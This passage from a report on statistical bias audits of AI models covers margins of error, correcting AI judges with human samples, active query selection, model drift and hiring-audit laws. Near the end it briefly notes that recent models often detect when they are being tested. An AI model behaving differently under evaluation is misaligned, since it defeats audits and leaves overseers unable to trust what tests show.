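A gap between groups depends less on how strict the raters are, since a strict rater usually raises both groups' rates. The auditor can compute the gap separately for each rater to check whether some are stricter about one group than about the other.

The choice of what to resample can change whether a result is significant. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models decide whether to invest in a startup, and how much, while varying the founder's name and university. Each run consisted of 5,400 calls to the model but used only 36 names, six for each of six ethnic or national origins. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 offered founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more than founders with White American names. A year later the difference was zero. This change was significant when Facchini treated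 each call as a separate observation (p < 0.001), but not when Facchini treated each name as one (p = 0.13, both corrected for nine tests). More calls with the same six French names give a more precise estimate of how the model treats those names, but not of how it treats founders with other French names.

Intervals from a single run can also be too narrow. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 favoured founders from elite universities by 0.71 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.77. Five weeks later, the same prompts and settings gave 0.88, with an interval from 0.82 to 0.93. Facchini repeated each run only once, so can't say whether the model had changed or its results normally vary this much. An auditor can measure the normal variation by running the whole test on several days before comparing the results with those of a later audit.

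### How many items an audit needs

If each item has one independent yes-or-no verdict, the margin of error for the gap between two groups is

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two rates and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of items. With rates of 9% and 15% and 400 items per group, the margin is 4.5 points, so the 6-point gap has an interval from 1.5 to 10.5. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 2,000 per group.

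An interval that includes zero doesn't show that a model treats two groups alike. If the measured gap is 1 point, the interval runs from −3 to 5, and the audit allows a gap of 2, the model could be within the limit or well outside it. The auditor can conclude that it is within the limit only if the whole interval lies between −2 and 2. Facchini ran a similar check, called an *equivalence test*, on nine effects of founders' names and universities in GPT-4.1. When the name was the unit of analysis, none of the nine had changed significantly over the year, but the data could rule out a change of 0.20 standard deviations for only five.

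### Correcting an AI judge with a small human sample

Having an AI judge rate more outputs doesn't remove the judge's own bias. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small human sample to estimate that bias and subtract it. The estimate is the judge's average on the large sample plus the average human-minus-judge difference on the small one:

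$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat y_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(y_j - \hat y_j)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the judge's verdict and $y$ is the human verdict, where 1 means harmful and 0 means harmless. The judge's sample has $n$ outputs and the human sample has $m$.

Suppose a judge labels 12% of outputs harmful for each of two groups, with 10,000 outputs per group. Its ratings alone show no gap, with a margin of error of 0.9 points. People then rate 400 outputs from each group, and their rate is 3 points lower than the judge's for group A and 3 points higher for group B. The corrected rates are 12 − 3 = 9% and 12 + 3 = 15%, a gap of 6 points.

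For the interval, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for the variance of each group's corrected rate. In simpler notation, it is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{d - b^2}{m}$$

where $p$ is the judge's rate, $d$ is the share of outputs on which the human and the judge disagree, and $b$ is the average difference between them. If they disagree on 9% of outputs, the judge's sample contributes 0.12 × 0.88/10,000 ≈ 0.00001, and the human sample contributes (0.09 − 0.03²)/400 ≈ 0.00022. Adding the variances of both groups, taking the square root and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.2 points. The interval for the gap therefore runs from about 2 to 10 points.

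The next table compares this with other ways of using the same data. It assumes that the judge also flags 12% of the 400 outputs that people rated.

| Method | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 outputs per group | 0 | −0.9 to 0.9 |
| People alone, 400 outputs per group | 6 | 1.5 to 10.5 |
| Both, with 9% disagreement | 6 | 1.8 to 10.2 |
| Both, with 4% disagreement | 6 | 3.1 to 8.9 |

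With 9% disagreement, the 20,000 judge verdicts improve precision about as much as 50 more human ratings per group would. For group A, the combined estimate is slightly less precise than the human ratings alone (a margin of 3.0 points against 2.8). The judge becomes useful when it disagrees with people less often. At 4% disagreement, an auditor without the judge would need about 970 human ratings per group to get the same precision. Before paying for thousands of judge verdicts, the auditor can estimate $d$ from the first few hundred human ratings and work out whether the verdicts would help.

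Each group needs its own correction. If the auditor pooled the 800 human-rated outputs, the differences of −3 and +3 would cancel, and the corrected rates would still be 12% for both groups. The outputs that people rate also have to be chosen at random within each group. If people rate only the outputs on which the judge seemed unsure, the average difference on those outputs is a poor estimate of the difference on the rest.

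Errors in the human labels carry over into the corrected estimate, because the method treats every disagreement as the judge's error. Suppose the 3 extra points for group B come from raters who mistake its dialect for aggression. The true gap would then be 3 points, but the corrected estimate would be 6. Collecting more ratings from similar people would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

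### Choosing queries to save calls to the model

Random sampling uses many queries on texts that reveal little about a gap between groups. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, January 2026) presents BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), a method that chooses the queries it estimates will be most informative. It measures the gap in AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If this probability is 0.90 for comments about one group and 0.76 for comments about another, the gap is 0.14.

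BAFA works in rounds:

1. Query the model on a small starting sample that covers both groups and both labels.
2. Train two small language models to reproduce the scores obtained so far within a set tolerance. Train one to make the gap between the groups as large as possible over the whole pool of texts, and the other to make it as small as possible.
3. Take the two resulting gaps as the upper and lower bounds.
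4. Query the audited model on the texts where the two small models disagree most, then train them again.
5. Stop when the bounds are close enough, and report the midpoint.

The researchers tested BAFA on a hate speech classifier that they had deliberately biased. To reduce the average error to 0.02, BAFA needed 144 queries, while random sampling with fixed shares for each group needed 5,956. They also tested it on GPT-4.1-mini, which inferred people's occupations from short biographies. There BAFA needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. The savings were smaller for a looser error of 0.05, where BAFA needed 80 queries instead of 452 on the classifier and 148 instead of 212 on GPT-4.1-mini.

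BAFA's bounds contained the true gap in more than 95% of rounds on the biased classifier, but in only 33% to 37% of rounds on GPT-4.1-mini, probably because the small models resembled it less. They missed by only about 0.01 on average, but the true gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045. An auditor therefore shouldn't report the bounds as a 95% interval, and they are more useful for deciding what to query next.

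BAFA also needs the correct label and the group for every text in the pool before it starts. It reduces calls to the audited model but not human labelling, which often costs more in a comparison with human judgement. Repeatedly training the small models takes considerable computing power, and Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with their aim of making audits affordable. BAFA is most useful when the labels already exist and the provider limits queries or charges heavily for them.

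### How long a result holds

Even a precise result describes the model only at the time of the audit. Facchini (November 2026) measured how such results change over time by running the same audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in total.

Only one of the four models from the first audit was still available in the same way a year later. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the platform that hosted DeepSeek's had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. OpenAI still offered GPT-4.1 under the same dated identifier, which is supposed to denote a fixed version, but the model's overall pattern of bias on identical prompts had changed (p = 0.005 for all nine effects together). The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, though this drop was not significant on its own when Facchini used names as the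 unit.

The evidence for a change under the same identifier comes from one joint test on one model, and the cause of any change is unknown. OpenAI may have altered how it runs the model or replaced the model itself, and the 2025 responses don't record which version produced them. A repeat five weeks after the 2026 audit detected no further change, which makes ordinary variation a less likely explanation, but a single repeat can't show how much results normally vary.

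Changes between a model and its successor were clearer, although for three of the four providers the comparison also spans a year. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, among the founders it funded, gave elite ones about €30,400 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often than others but gave them only €9,400 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by about two thirds.

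The direction of the bias lasted longer than its size. All 16 runs on the original pitch, across five providers, favoured elite founders. This preference may have an economic justification, and Facchini doesn't call it unfair. The result suggests that, at least for this task, an audit's finding about the direction of a bias can stay valid for longer than its estimate of the size.

Facchini also read the providers' policies. The promised notice before a provider retires a generally available model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral both promised six months and gave three for the models in the study. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. Facchini therefore proposes that:

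- auditors test a provider's successive models, instead of treating one model's result as lasting evidence
- providers state in every response which model version produced it
- organisations repeat the audit when a provider announces a replacement, redirects requests or changes a version marker, instead of waiting for a fixed date
- organisations keep the exact prompts and scoring rules, so that they can tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

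Audits run only after announced changes would have missed the change in GPT-4.1, because OpenAI did not announce it. An organisation also needs to run a small fixed test regularly, for example every month, and a full audit if the result changes by more than it usually varies between runs. Recent models often detect when someone is testing them, so even an up-to-date audit may not describe how they behave in ordinary use.

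An auditor can reuse human ratings for a new model if people rated the inputs, such as the comments that a moderation model reads. If people rated the model's replies, the auditor needs ratings of the new replies. The auditor also needs to re-estimate the correction for an AI judge, because the judge may make different mistakes on a new model's writing.

### What current rules require

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion, whether or not they contain a language model. Employers must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes the law as in force in August 2026. The New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased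 risk for employers* (2026).

*The Rules of the City of New York*, as adopted in 2023, require the auditor to calculate the share of applicants that the tool selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each share by that of the most selected group to get an *impact ratio*. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The rules set no pass mark. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces them, explains that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

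The rules don't require confidence intervals either. In the city's example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 white men, an impact ratio of 0.79. Under US federal guidance on employment discrimination, a ratio below 0.8 is a possible warning sign. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.44 to 1.40, and selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rules let auditors exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids such unstable ratios but leaves those groups unchecked.

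The European Union's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk. It requires monitoring throughout a system's life and a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so an auditor should check which timetable applies. Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to a model that someone else's high-risk system relies on.

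Neither law requires a comparison with human judgement. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which means a person must be able to monitor and override them, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether they judge cases as people would.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how an audit in the style of Local Law 144 can miss a disparity. The Stanford-led study analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company pymetrics had screened all of the applicants between 2018 and 2022, using classifiers that scored how they played online games. These classifiers were not language models, but the statistical problem is the same.

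Across all positions, the classifiers recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. With about 155,000 applications from Black applicants, the margin of error for their rate is only about a quarter of a percentage point. The researchers also analysed each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 10.6% had an impact ratio for Black applicants that was below 0.8 and statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

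A narrow interval around the pooled ratio would not have revealed this, because the pooled ratio does not measure the impact on people applying for a particular job. The example in New York's rules combines applicants from several employers in the same way. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring the impact for each position, which leaves fewer applicants in each calculation and so widens the intervals. Their results probably understate the problem, since about 60% of applicants gave no race and many positions had too few applicants to analyse.
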